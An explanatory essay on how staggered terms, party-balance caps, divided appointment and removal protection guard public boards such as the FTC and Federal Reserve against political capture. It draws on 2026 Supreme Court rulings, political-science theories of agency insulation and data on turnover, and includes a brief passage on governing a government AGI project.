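# Staggered terms, party balance and divided appointment as protections against capture of public boards

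## What are these rules, and what kind of capture are they meant to prevent?

Governments often give decisions to a board instead of one official. A board is any public body led by several members who decide by vote, such as a central bank, election commission, trade regulator or constitutional court. Lawmakers who create a board usually want it to have some independence from whoever holds power, and they often try to protect that independence by regulating who sits on it. They give members fixed terms that end in different years, cap the number who may come from one political party, or divide the power to choose members between institutions.

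These rules are meant to prevent capture, in which one leader, party or interest controls a public body so that it serves them rather than its legal purpose. A captured competition regulator might investigate companies that had annoyed the president and leave the president's donors alone. It might also go easy on the industry its members came from. Either can happen without a bribe or a broken law if one person or group controls enough of the appointments.

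### The structure of the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer-protection law, has had all these kinds of rules since Congress created it in 1914. One paragraph of the U.S. Code, *Federal Trade Commission established; membership; vacancies; seal*, contains them. Five commissioners lead the agency. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same party, and each full term lasts seven years.

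The terms are staggered to end in different years, so the seats do not all fall vacant at once. Congress set this up by giving the first five commissioners terms of three, four, five, six and seven years. The Federal Trade Commission (2018) dates the first expiry to 25 September 1917 in a chart of its past members. Every later term runs for seven years, so one term ends in each of five successive years and none ends in the next two. To preserve this timetable, anyone who fills a vacancy partway through a term gets only the rest of that term. Otherwise, a president who filled three vacancies in one year would start three seven-year terms that all ended in the same year.

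A commissioner whose term has run out may lawfully stay on as a holdover until a successor takes office. Congress added this provision in 1938. It keeps the board staffed while the president and the Senate argue about a replacement, and it also means that the official end of a term only makes a replacement possible.

The limit of three members from one party is a party-balance rule, but the president's party can still hold a majority. The law also does not reserve the other two seats for the main opposition party; the FTC's chart has codes for Independents and Progressives as well as for Democrats and Republicans. The president chooses the chair from among the sitting commissioners, a power the commission itself held until 1950. The chair supervises the staff, distributes the work and controls spending, within policies set by the full commission. A new president therefore gains considerable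 influence on the first day, before any seat opens.

Another rule is the quorum, the minimum number of members a board needs in order to act lawfully. In *Quorums* (2005), the Federal Trade Commission relaxed its own requirement from a majority of its members to a majority of those in office and not recused, meaning not standing aside because of a conflict of interest. The commission explained that a quorum rule exists to stop an unduly small group from acting in the whole body's name. Yet its new rule set no fixed minimum. With two commissioners in office, both must take part, and with only one, that one would be enough. The statute also lets the remaining commissioners use all the agency's powers despite vacancies, so emptying seats at the FTC leaves fewer people in charge but does not halt the agency.

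### The routes to control

Staggered terms prevent a new leader from replacing a whole board on taking office, because most members' terms have not yet expired. They do not stop a leader or party that waits and gives each seat to an ally as it comes free. Party-balance rules address this by requiring the appointer to choose at least some members from outside the party. These rules in turn depend on staggered terms, without which an incoming president could pick all five commissioners at once, choosing three loyalists and two outsiders who are easy to influence.

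Divided appointment prevents one institution from choosing every member on its own, because whoever controlled that institution could eventually control the board. The FTC has a mild version, in which the president and the Senate must agree on each person. This is a real obstacle mainly when different parties control the two. A stronger version gives different institutions their own seats to fill. Of the 25 directors of the Second Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1816, the president appointed five and private stockholders appointed the other twenty, as Chief Justice John Roberts recounted in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). President Andrew Jackson, who could not control the bank, vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832. The US Constitution restricts who may appoint people to offices that carry executive power, which limits how far Congress can copy the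 bank's design for those offices.

These rules govern how people get onto a board, but they don't stop a president from dismissing members who are already there. Under at-will removal, the president can dismiss an official without giving a reason, so a seven-year term gives a member little security. In *Cook*, the Supreme Court described the end date of such a term as a ceiling on time in office, not a floor. Congress therefore usually paired fixed terms with for-cause protection, which allows dismissal only for stated reasons. For FTC commissioners, those reasons were inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance in office.

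### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

The Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Herbert Hoover had reappointed William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman, to the FTC. Franklin Roosevelt wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal and asked Humphrey to resign. When Humphrey refused, Roosevelt fired him without stating a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

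Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, the Court had let a president fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent and had described the president's removal power in very broad terms. In *Humphrey's Executor* it ruled unanimously that *Myers* did not apply to the FTC. The Court considered the commission's work "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" because it helped courts and Congress and held no part of the executive power. Congress could therefore protect its members from removal. Within weeks the House wrote the same protection into the bill that created the National Labor Relations Board, and Congress set up many more agencies on this model over the following decades.

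Humphrey was a poor example of an independent expert. In a separate opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that Humphrey owed his seat to party loyalty and had close ties to lumber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. For-cause protection blocks capture by a later president, but it can also entrench an earlier president's choice because it protects members whether or not they deserved their seats.

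*Slaughter* ended the protection at the agency where the Court had upheld it. When Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a new chair on his first day, and a few weeks later the outgoing chair, Lina Khan, gave up her seat, as departing chairs customarily do. That left two members from each party. In March, while his nominee for Khan's seat awaited a Senate vote, Trump fired both remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their continued service did not fit his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which considered itself bound by *Humphrey's Executor*.

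On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, holding that the FTC's for-cause removal provision violates the separation of powers. Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who cannot carry out the laws alone and so needs subordinates to use that power on the president's behalf. He argued that voters can hold the president responsible for what those subordinates do only if the president can remove them. He found support in *Myers* and in the debates of the First Congress in 1789, which he read as recognizing a presidential removal power that Congress could not cut back.

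The remaining question was whether the FTC uses executive power, and the majority did not think it was close. The commission writes rules with the force of law, judges alleged violations in its own proceedings and sues companies in federal court, where in 2025 it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. The majority thought that little of *Humphrey's Executor* had survived later cases, and it overruled what was left. The ruling went against the removal clause but did not strike down the staggered terms or the party cap.

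Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution contains no such rule. Apart from impeachment, its text does not mention removal, and in her view this leaves Congress and the president to settle the matter by legislation. They had done so since 1887, when Congress gave members of the new Interstate Commerce Commission for-cause protection, and presidents of both parties had signed similar laws. She also argued that without removal protection the other rules may lose their effect. A president can get around a party-balance rule by firing the members from the other party, and can cut any fixed term short. By the day of the decision, the FTC was down to two commissioners.

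Roberts, writing for the majority, answered the idea that independence prevents capture by arguing that an agency that does not fear the president is still subject to politics. It tends to become more obedient to Congress, he wrote, and voters lose sight of whom to blame. The argument has some merit, since Congress controls most agencies' budgets and its committees can put pressure on commissioners. But it concerns who should have influence over a board, and does not show that a board is any harder to capture when one person can dismiss its members. Gorsuch voted with the majority but was uneasy about this. Congress had given these agencies power to make rules and judge disputes on the understanding that presidents would not control them, and now presidents would. He worried that a business out of favor with the White House might fend off one agency only to face another.

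### What the Court left open

The majority did not define the limits of executive power, and it set aside several kinds of office. Some bodies that Congress creates have no executive power, possibly including those that only investigate and report to Congress. The Court also left open removal protections for judges on courts outside Article III, the part of the Constitution that gives ordinary federal judges life tenure, such as the Tax Court. It said that its opinion did not condemn the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Justice Clarence Thomas declined to join this part of the opinion, so it had five votes. The law firm Jones Day (2026) adds that the decision does not directly address civil servants or inferior officers, who work under more senior appointees, though it invites the argument that presidents may remove them too.

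The Supreme Court ruled separately on the Federal Reserve the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*. The Fed's board has seven governors, who serve staggered fourteen-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump tried to fire one of them, Lisa Cook, whose term runs to 2038. He cited an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the board. No president had tried to fire a governor before. A district court ordered that she stay in office while her lawsuit continued, and the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to suspend that order.

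The refusal was on procedural grounds. Cook had a right to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before any dismissal, but she had received only a social media post that told her to resign and linked to a news article. The Supreme Court required some explanation of the evidence, some way to respond and a deadline, and said a written exchange would be enough. The justices did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, or whether the allegation, if true, would amount to cause. They said only that the threshold for cause is substantial and depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. They left the president free to try again to dismiss her.

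In early August 2026, ABC News reported in *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026) that the White House had demanded a response from Lisa Cook, and CBS News reported in *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board* that it had told her Trump was considering dismissing her. This appears to be the step he had skipped the year before.

The Court went further than it needed to in *Cook*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that the Court held the governors' protection to be constitutional. It did so because the First and Second Banks of the United States, set up by the founding generation and its successors, also stood outside presidential control. Other boards would find that reason hard to rely on. Even for the Federal Reserve, the majority warned that it was not approving any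 new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy.

### Why an AGI project raises the same question

If a government ran its own project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, some board would have to govern or oversee it, and whoever controlled that board might control an unusually powerful technology. Capturing it would bring far more power than capturing a trade regulator, and a later election might not be enough to undo the damage. In the United States, a board with authority to direct such a project would probably hold executive power, and it would have no eighteenth-century precedent to support protecting its members from removal. After *Slaughter*, the president could dismiss them at will, whatever their terms and parties. A board that only investigated the project and reported to Congress would be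 more likely to keep its protection, but it would not direct the project.

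## Why would politicians in power insulate an agency from themselves?

In 1914, President Woodrow Wilson and the Democratic majority in Congress could have made the FTC take orders from Wilson, but they gave its members seven-year terms that made them hard for him to replace. Political scientists call this insulation, which means designing an agency so that elected politicians have less control over it. It seems an odd choice for politicians in power, because they give up some of the control they have just won.

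### Protecting a policy from the next government

The political scientist Terry Moe gave the best-known explanation in "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989). A winning coalition, meaning the politicians who pass a law and the interest groups behind them, can design a new agency largely as it likes, but its opponents may win the next election and gain the legal right to redirect the agency or dismantle it. Moe called this political uncertainty. To guard against it, the coalition insulates the agency from whoever holds office, even though this also limits its own control.

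Fixed terms and party-balance rules are two ways to insulate an agency. A coalition can also write a detailed law that leaves little room for later discretion, staff the agency with professionals who will resist interference, or give the courts a larger role. All of these make the agency harder for its creators to steer. Rui de Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, quotes Moe's conclusion that winners choose designs they would "never favor on technical grounds alone". Legislators go along because, as David Lewis (2004) explains in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, interest groups give less credit for a benefit that they expect to vanish after an election.

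Moe also argued that the losing side helps design the agency, since a bill's supporters usually need some of its opponents' votes. Opponents want an agency that works badly. Wikisum's *Moe*, an archived set of graduate students' notes on the chapter, lists their usual demands, including easy access for politicians and plenty of chances to appeal and delay. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, has features from both sides. Labor unions, worried about future governments, insisted on rules that would force the agency to act. Business groups got the work divided, with research going to a separate institute. An awkward structure therefore doesn't prove that an agency's supporters were protecting it, because opponents may have asked for the awkward parts.

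### A worked example

A simple model shows when a coalition gains from insulating an agency. Suppose a policy is worth 1 to the coalition when it controls the agency and 0 when its rival does. Under an insulated board, the policy is worth *v*, between 0 and 1, whoever wins. Let *p* be the coalition's probability of keeping power. Without insulation, the policy's expected value is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. The coalition therefore insulates the agency when *v* is greater than *p*.

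If *v* is 0.6, the coalition insulates the agency only when its chance of staying in power is below 60%. Insulating would gain it 0.1 if that chance were 50%, but lose it 0.2 if the chance were 80%.

This calculation ignores the present term, in which the coalition would fully control an uninsulated agency. Over the present term and one more, an uninsulated agency is worth 1 + *p* and an insulated one is worth 1.2, so the coalition insulates only if its chance of staying in power is below 20%. Over ten terms, the threshold rises to about 56% if that chance is the same at each election. Politicians who think mainly about the next few years should therefore rarely want insulation, even when they expect to lose.

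Risk aversion, by contrast, makes insulation more attractive, because a coalition that fears losing everything will accept a worse average outcome in exchange for certainty. If it values each outcome at its square root, a certain 0.6 is worth about 0.77 to it, so it will insulate the agency whenever its chance of staying in power is below about 77%.

The model also assumes that the coalition designs the board alone. If opponents bargain for a weak agency and reduce *v* to 0.4, a coalition with an even chance of staying in power does better without insulation. The model further assumes that the protection will last. Now that presidents can dismiss FTC commissioners at will under *Slaughter*, the value of such a board depends much more on who wins the next election, so a coalition has less reason to create one.

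### Which groups insulate

Moe treated uncertainty about who will hold power as a general condition of democracy. In a 2002 paper in the *American Political Science Review*, de Figueiredo objected that this uncertainty varies. Environmentalists and consumer groups, two of Moe's main examples, had rarely held power, so they had good reason to protect what they won from later reversal. Moe did not ask whether big business, which usually won, would also give up control of an agency to protect its gains.

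De Figueiredo analyzed the question with two repeated games between rival groups. In each round, one group comes to power by chance, starts or keeps its own program, and decides whether to scrap its rival's. A group gets 1 when only its own program is running and 0 when only its rival's is. When both programs run, each group gets β, an amount between 0 and 1. A group that scraps its rival's program can expect retaliation every time the rival returns to power.

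In the first game, the groups cannot insulate their programs, but they can still protect them by leaving each other's alone. This cooperation is easiest to sustain when the groups are equally likely to win power. Suppose each group values a payoff in the next round at nine tenths of the same payoff now. Evenly matched groups can then cooperate if β is at least 0.55. A group that wins 80% of the time has little to fear from retaliation and will cooperate only if β is at least 0.82. Greater uncertainty can therefore make politicians less destructive, whereas Moe expected it to make them more destructive.

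In the second game, each group can insulate its program when it first takes power. An insulated program survives forever but is worth less to the group. Both groups insulate if the loss is small, neither does if it is large, and only the group that seldom wins does if it is in between. The small model above gives the same pattern. With *v* at 0.6, a party with a 30% chance of winning insulates and its rival with a 70% chance does not. At even odds, both insulate when *v* is 0.6 and neither does when it is 0.45.

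De Figueiredo concluded that electoral weakness predicts insulation better than uncertainty does. The protective rules burden weak groups' programs, which work less well and may seem to confirm that the groups were not fit to govern. His conclusion describes what rational groups would do under the assumptions of a game-theoretic model. He illustrated it with the histories of radio regulation and tariffs, which do not amount to a statistical test.

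### Fixing in advance whom an agency will hear

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast offered a different account in two articles published in 1987 and 1989. They argued that the House, the Senate and the president may all prefer a new policy to the existing one, but each could later press the agency to pull the policy its own way, and a promise not to do so is hard to believe. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989) describes an agency's structure and procedures as an agreement, made in advance, that limits this opportunism.

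The agreement must also restrain the agency, whose staff know more than legislators and may have their own aims. Legislators would waste that expertise if they specified every decision, but they can decide who will have a say. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011) gives the example of a US agency that must publish a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it. The delay gives affected groups time to object and to alert Congress, and their comments become part of the information the agency uses to decide. Legislators can favor an industry more directly by giving it its own regulator, which will hear from that industry more than from anyone else. Scholars call this deck-stacking. In extreme cases it is hard to distinguish from capture, except that the legislature arranged it.

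Party-balance rules can serve a similar purpose if minority members warn Congress when the majority strays. Feinstein and Hemel (2018) call this idea the monitoring account in *Partisan Balance with Bite*.

Moe argues that the coalition mainly fears the next government, so it wants an agency that politicians of any kind will struggle to influence. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast see the main danger in the agency itself and the coalition's own partners. In their account, the coalition wants the agency to keep responding to the groups that the law was meant to serve. Moe therefore expects clumsy agencies, while deck-stacking can in principle produce one that works as its creators intended. Staggered terms fit Moe's account better because they slow down a new president but don't make commissioners listen to a particular group.

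Some evidence counts against the deck-stacking theory. Gersen describes Steven Balla's 1998 study of the Health Care Financing Administration, the agency that then ran Medicare, which had to take public comments on a new system for paying doctors. Balla found the agency more responsive to physicians who expected lower fees than to those the reform was supposed to help. One case cannot refute the theory, but this one suggests that opening a procedure to everyone may help whoever has most to lose.

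### Why the next majority does not simply repeal the law

A coalition insulates a policy because it expects to lose the power to make laws, but the insulation works only while the law creating it survives. Lewis pointed out that this is a problem for both theories. Moe answered that US laws are hard to pass and therefore hard to repeal, because the House, the Senate or the president can block a change. In a two-party parliamentary system, one party usually controls both government and legislature, so a new majority can undo the structure much more easily. Moe and Michael Caldwell argued that politicians in such systems protect policies in other ways, such as spreading the benefits so widely that cutting them would be unpopular.

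Lewis doubted that this was enough even in the United States. He had earlier found that close to 60% of the agencies created since 1946 had been abolished, and that abolition became much more likely after a change of party control. But he also found that, among agencies created between 1946 and 1997, those insulated from the president tended to last significantly longer. He argued that a president has less chance to pull such agencies away from what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to abolish them.

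Much of the insulation of US agencies limits the president more than it limits Congress. In 1938, Senator Harry Truman argued that the Interstate Commerce Commission should regulate waterways, because transport should be "no political football". A cabinet department would have answered to each new president, while Truman and other senators would have kept much of their influence over the commission.

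### Evidence from US agencies

Lewis had tested part of this reasoning in a 2003 book, *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design*, which also covered agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He recorded each agency's location in government and whether it had any of four other insulating features, including a multi-member board and fixed terms. He expected Congress to insulate agencies more often under divided government, when the president's party does not control both chambers, but only if the opposing majority was large enough to get its way. He found that divided government made insulation more likely once the House majority reached roughly 57% to 63%.

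In *The Genesis of Independent Agencies*, Corrigan and Revesz (2017) disputed Lewis's conclusion, arguing that his own estimates implied that divided government made insulation less likely in almost all plausible circumstances. In a new dataset of 68 agencies created by statute between 1887 and 2015, they found that Congress was less likely to insulate an agency when the president was popular, and more likely when the party opposing the president held a larger Senate majority. Both results fit the idea that politicians weigh who will control the agency, although a popular president may simply be better at getting a bill changed. These factors explained little of the variation in insulation.

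Lewis (2018), in *Disentangling Whether Divided Government Increases the Probability of Insulation in Agency Design*, accepted several criticisms of his earlier book. It had equated fixed terms with removal protection and given predictions without margins of error. When he added those margins, the estimates for large majorities were still in the direction he expected, but for four of the five features he could not rule out that divided government had no effect. Majorities that large occurred in only about a fifth of his cases.

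Lewis objected that Corrigan and Revesz had left out agencies inside larger departments, most of those created by executive action, and any abolished before 2015. This removed many uninsulated agencies and left a sample in which 53 of 68 had some insulation, which would tend to hide an effect of divided government. Corrigan and Revesz report that, for a Senate majority of a given size, insulation is more likely when the Senate and the president are of the same party, but Lewis reads their models as showing the opposite. The link between divided government and insulation is plausible but weakly supported.

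It is also an indirect test of Moe's argument, because divided government measures a disagreement that already exists, while his coalition fears losing power later. Gersen describes two studies with closer measures, and both favor Moe. B. Dan Wood and John Bohte found in 2004 that an agency's structural independence depended heavily on legislative turnover and on conflict between the legislature and the executive around the time it was created. Craig Volden found that US state legislators used insulated boards more when they faced greater political uncertainty.

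Individual cases are harder to interpret. Democrats controlled the presidency and both chambers when they created the FTC, so divided government cannot explain its design. But Wilson was the first Democratic president since 1897 and had won against a split Republican Party, so a Republican return to power was easy to imagine. Fear of losing power explains the National Labor Relations Board less well. Congress protected its members from removal in 1935, when Democrats held about three quarters of House seats and had little obvious reason to fear losing control. Moe could reply that the unions behind the law had long been weak and doubted their luck would last. That may be right, but the theory is difficult to disprove if its supporters can choose after the fact whether it applies to the party or the interest group.

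### Constitutional courts as insurance

The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg applied similar reasoning to constitutional courts abroad in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003). A party that helps write a constitution may lose the first elections held under it. A strong constitutional court is a form of insurance because it gives the party somewhere to challenge the winners, though the same court will restrict the party if it wins. The party is mainly protecting its own position in opposition, whereas Moe's coalition protects a particular policy. A court set up this way may also be more secure than an ordinary law, since constitutions are usually harder to change.

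Ginsburg compared Taiwan, Mongolia and South Korea. When South Korean politicians negotiated a new constitution in 1987, no faction could be sure of winning the presidency, and they created a constitutional court with nine seats. The president, the legislature and the chief justice each fill three. In Taiwan, one party had ruled for decades and had little need of insurance against losing power, and the constitutional court remained weak until the country began to democratize. The theory predicts this pattern, but three countries are too few to separate the effect of party competition from the other changes that took place as they became democracies.

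## How long do staggered terms delay a takeover of a board?

The delay that staggered terms impose on a new government depends partly on the number of seats and the length of the terms. On a board with *n* seats and terms of *T* years, one seat comes open every *T*/*n* years if the terms are evenly spaced. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has five seats and five-year terms, so one term ends every year. The Federal Reserve's board has seven seats and fourteen-year terms, so one term ends every two years.

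A president who starts with no allies on the board needs three openings to appoint a majority at the SEC and four at the Fed. Staggered terms delay a president only if members are protected from dismissal, and FTC commissioners no longer are after *Slaughter*.

### The timetable on paper

Feinstein and Hemel use the SEC as an example. Suppose that no party-balance rule applied and that a president had filled all five seats over eight years in office. Because SEC terms end in June, a successor from the other party taking office in January could replace one member each June and would gain a majority with the third replacement, about 29 months into a 48-month term. If Barack Obama had left five like-minded commissioners behind, Donald Trump would have waited until June 2019 for a majority.

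The SEC's party-balance rule allows no more than three of its five commissioners to come from one party. A new president therefore inherits at most three opponents and needs only one of their seats to gain a majority. The first of those seats may open in June, five months into the presidency, or in a later year if friendly members' terms end first. If the five terms end in random order, a president facing three opponents has a 60% chance of gaining a majority in the first June, 30% in the second and 10% in the third. The average wait is about 11 months.

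A party-balance rule thus speeds up a change of control, even though it is meant to prevent capture, because it also kept the previous president from filling the board with allies. Feinstein and Hemel raised this point against Ronald Krotoszynski and two coauthors, who had argued that party-balance rules combined with removal protection unconstitutionally force presidents to rely on their political enemies. Feinstein and Hemel's argument holds only if cross-party appointees share their own party's views. If Obama could have filled the Republican seats with liberals registered as Republicans, Trump would still have faced five opponents.

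The Fed's board turns over much more slowly. According to the Federal Reserve, one term ends on 31 January of each even-numbered year. Presidents take office in January of an odd-numbered year, so they can fill one seat after a year and another every two years after that. A president who began with seven opponents on the board would not have a majority of four until seven years in, near the end of a second term. But the Fed has no party-balance rule, so one party could eventually fill all seven seats.

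### How long presidents have actually taken

Lewis and the legal scholar Neal Devins measured how long new presidents actually took to get a majority from their own party on twelve commissions, including the SEC and the FTC but not the Fed (*Not-So-Independent Agencies*, 2008). The study covered the first terms of presidents from Warren Harding, who took office in 1921, to George W. Bush. When the White House had changed parties, getting a majority took 13 to 14 months on average. When a president succeeded someone from the same party, it took only one or two months, since a majority from that party was often already in place.

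Presidents took much longer, 26 months on average, to appoint a majority of the members themselves. If members follow their party, a new president gains control at 13 or 14 months, but if they stay loyal to whoever appointed them, the previous president's influence lasts about a year longer.

Devins and Lewis argue that party has become the better guide as Democrats and Republicans have moved apart, especially since about 1980. This makes the shorter figure, the wait for a party majority, more relevant today, but that wait has also grown. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush took 20 months on average to get party majorities. Polarization seems to have lengthened the wait, but it probably also gave them more influence than earlier presidents once they had majorities, because members of the president's party had become less likely to disagree with him.

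The two researchers had suspected that commissioners left so often that fixed terms hardly constrained presidents, but they found the opposite. Their suspicion came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which turned out not to be typical of the other commissions. Bush quickly appointed three of its members in 2001, and two years later it relaxed its limits on owning both newspapers and television stations.

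Their average of 13 to 14 months is a little longer than the 11 months in the SEC example. The comparison is rough, because the commissions have terms of different lengths. Still, presidents should have taken less time than the example suggests, because they usually inherited some vacancies. After a change of party there were 0.76 vacancies per commission, about twice as many as after other handovers.

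Most of those vacancies did not help change the majority, because the new president's own party had held the seats. Outgoing presidents tend to give members of their own party the terms with the longest left to run, so the terms that end soon after a handover often belong to the incoming party. The new president has to fill these seats just to get back to two out of five. Members of the other party also tend to stay longer after a change of party in the White House. They left about four and a half months before their terms ended, compared with 11 months for members of the president's party.

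### Holdovers and slow confirmations

The end of an opponent's term may not change control either. Suppose a board is split three to two against the president, and the term of one of the three ends. Without a holdover rule, the board is then tied two to two, so the old majority loses control. If the member can stay as a holdover, the old majority keeps control until a successor takes office. Senators who prefer the existing board can then preserve it by not voting on a nominee.

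Devins and Lewis found that presidents who took office under divided government inherited about half as many vacant seats as those whose party controlled Congress. They also found that commissioners had become more likely to stay after their terms expired. A quarter of the commissioners who left during George W. Bush's first term had outstayed their terms, compared with about 15% during Dwight Eisenhower's.

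Holdover rules can also suit a president, who may prefer to keep a friendly member in an expired seat and avoid a confirmation fight. But the member is less secure once the term expires, because the president can nominate a replacement at any time.

Confirmation has become slower since the mid-1970s. By the end of 2007, two members of the six-seat Federal Election Commission were still serving after their terms had expired, three had temporary appointments that the president had made without a Senate vote, and one seat was empty. Democrats were blocking one Republican nominee, and Republicans refused to let the Senate confirm the others without him.

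Ronald Reagan's first months show how much the delay depends on the Senate. Confirmation was already getting slower, but Reagan still won party majorities quickly. A Republican Senate confirmed his first five new nominees within a month of their nominations, and he made six temporary appointments in his first year. The longest delays were for people he renominated, who already held seats. With the same staggered terms, a president facing a hostile Senate could have waited much longer.

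### Members who leave early

Early departures shorten the delay. If members of a board with *n* seats stay for an average of *A* years, a president who serves *Y* years can expect to make about *Y* × *n*/*A* appointments. At the Fed, which has seven seats, a president would make about two appointments in four years (4 × 7/14) if members stayed an average of fourteen years, and about 5.6 if they stayed an average of five.

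This formula assumes that average tenure does not change, new members fill empty seats promptly, and departures are spread evenly over time instead of bunching around elections.

The actual figure for the Fed is between those two examples. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Board* (2026) gives an average tenure of 6.8 years for governors who served after the board's reorganization in 1936. Half of them stayed for 5.2 years or less. By the dates it gives, only eight lasted fourteen years or more, all with more than one appointment.

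With an average stay of 6.8 years, the formula predicts about 4.1 appointments in four years. Presidents have appointed 82 new governors since 1936, or about 3.6 every four years. That is below the prediction but well above the two scheduled by the official timetable. Vacancies probably explain much of the shortfall. Between August 1979 and May 2026, the board had all seven governors only about two fifths of the time.

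A seat can also stay empty until a president of the other party fills it. Sarah Bloom Raskin, an Obama appointee, left the Fed in March 2014. Her successor, the Trump appointee Christopher Waller, did not take office until December 2020.

Federal Reserve governors usually have ordinary reasons for leaving early. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, most are appointed to finish someone else's term, so they never have fourteen years to serve. Many are professors whose universities will hold their jobs for only two or three years. Others leave for another job, as Lael Brainard did in early 2023 to run the White House National Economic Council, according to Brookings.

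Counting appointments overstates a president's control, because some of them replace the president's own earlier appointees. Suppose every governor is equally likely to leave in any given year, however long they have served. After four years, a president's appointees would hold about 3.1 of the seven seats if governors stayed 6.8 years on average, and about 3.9 if they stayed five. A one-term president could therefore expect to get close to a majority, even though the timetable of terms would open only two seats.

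Gerald Ford took office in August 1974, and by mid-February 1976 four of the seven governors were his appointees. He appointed a fifth in June 1976. On the official timetable, four terms take at least six years to run out, but three of the five governors who left during his presidency had served for less than four years.

### Turnover as a sign of independence

The length of a term in the statute is a poor guide to how quickly a board's membership changes. With fourteen-year terms, about 7% of the seats on the Fed's board should turn over each year, but members' average stay implies about 15%. Actual turnover can also be a rough measure of independence. If the heads of a central bank keep leaving before their terms end, the government may be pushing them out, even if the law forbids it.

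High turnover alone is weak evidence of political pressure, because an official may leave for other reasons, such as a professor returning to a university after three years. Low turnover can also mislead, since an official may last a long time by doing what the government wants.

Devins and Lewis found that between 1930 and 1980 the average member of a US commission left nine to seventeen months before the end of the term. By George W. Bush's presidency, the gap had shrunk to two months. They link this change to growing partisanship among members, who they say stayed because they did not want the other party to fill their seats. A count of departures would therefore be more informative if it separated those that followed a change of government from the rest and recorded who chose each successor.

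### Choosing when to leave

Members can undermine staggered terms by timing their resignations so that a friendly president chooses their successors. Devins and Lewis found a gap between the president's party and the opposition that is consistent with such timing. But a new administration also offers jobs to its supporters, as Joe Biden's did to Brainard, and this would produce the same gap even if no member planned to hand over a seat.

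The rule that a replacement serves only the rest of the term reduces the reward for resigning early. If a Fed governor with a year left resigns under a friendly president, that president can fill the seat for only one year. If every appointee started a new term, the same resignation would let the president fill it for fourteen. The rule does not reduce the value of staying, because a member who stays still keeps an unfriendly president from filling the seat.

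Board chairs customarily leave when the presidency changes parties, which often hurts their own party. Lina Khan's departure left the FTC tied, so Trump needed the Senate to confirm only one Republican to gain a majority. If the outgoing chair of such a board always leaves at once, staggered terms hardly delay a new party majority, and the wait depends mainly on how quickly the Senate confirms one person.

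Fed chairs also tend to leave the board when they stop being chair. They can stay, because the chair's four-year term is separate from the fourteen-year term as governor. Before Jerome Powell, the last to stay was Marriner Eccles, who lost the chair in 1948 and remained a governor until 1951, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*.

### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

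Powell's decision to stay mattered because Trump was one seat short of a majority of appointees. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, two governors he had appointed in his first term, Waller and Michelle Bowman, were still on the board. According to Axios' *How Trump could (and couldn't) reshape the Fed* (2024), no other seat was due to open until Adriana Kugler's term ended in January 2026. Powell's term as governor runs to January 2028, so if seats had opened only when terms expired, Trump would have had to wait three years for the fourth appointee he needed for a majority.

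Kugler left the Federal Reserve Board in August 2025, almost six months before her term ended. Trump's appointee Stephen Miran took her seat in September for the rest of that term, then stayed on as a holdover after it ended in January 2026. Kevin Warsh replaced him in May and became chair, so Trump's two appointments gained him only one seat. Warsh's term as governor ends in January 2040, fourteen years after Kugler's was due to end, so Miran's extra months shortened Warsh's time in the seat without changing the date when the term ends.

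A fourth appointee would have made Trump's appointees a majority of the Fed's seven governors. A majority controls the Fed's budget and staffing and has power over the choice of presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks (Fortune, 2025). Trump's appointees would still have been a minority on the twelve-member committee that sets interest rates, which includes regional bank presidents.

The governors whose departure would have opened that seat stayed. Michael Barr resigned as vice chair for supervision in February 2025 but remained a governor, with a term that lasts until 2032. Powell stayed after his term as chair expired in May 2026. Lisa Cook kept her seat through the courts. In November 2026 she declined to attend a White House hearing (Koroes, 2026, *Lisa Cook declines to attend ‘unfair’ White House hearing*), and her lawyer said Trump had already decided to fire her.

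By then the midterm elections had given Democrats control of the next Senate. Irwin (2026), in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, expects that Senate to block nominees it considers too close to the administration, even if Trump succeeds in removing Cook. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who is due to chair the committee that handles Fed nominations, has called Warsh a "sock puppet", and only one Democratic senator voted to confirm him. Trump still gained a seat, but the timetable helped keep him short of a majority until Democrats won the Senate.

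Irwin suggests that Powell, Barr and Philip Jefferson, the vice chair, may now feel freer to leave early, because they can expect the Senate to reject a loyalist as their replacement. But early departures could give Trump's appointees a majority even if the Senate blocked every replacement. The board has three Trump appointees and four other governors, so it would be split three to three if one of the four left, and Trump's appointees would outnumber the rest by three to two if two left.

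## Should board members be allowed a second term?

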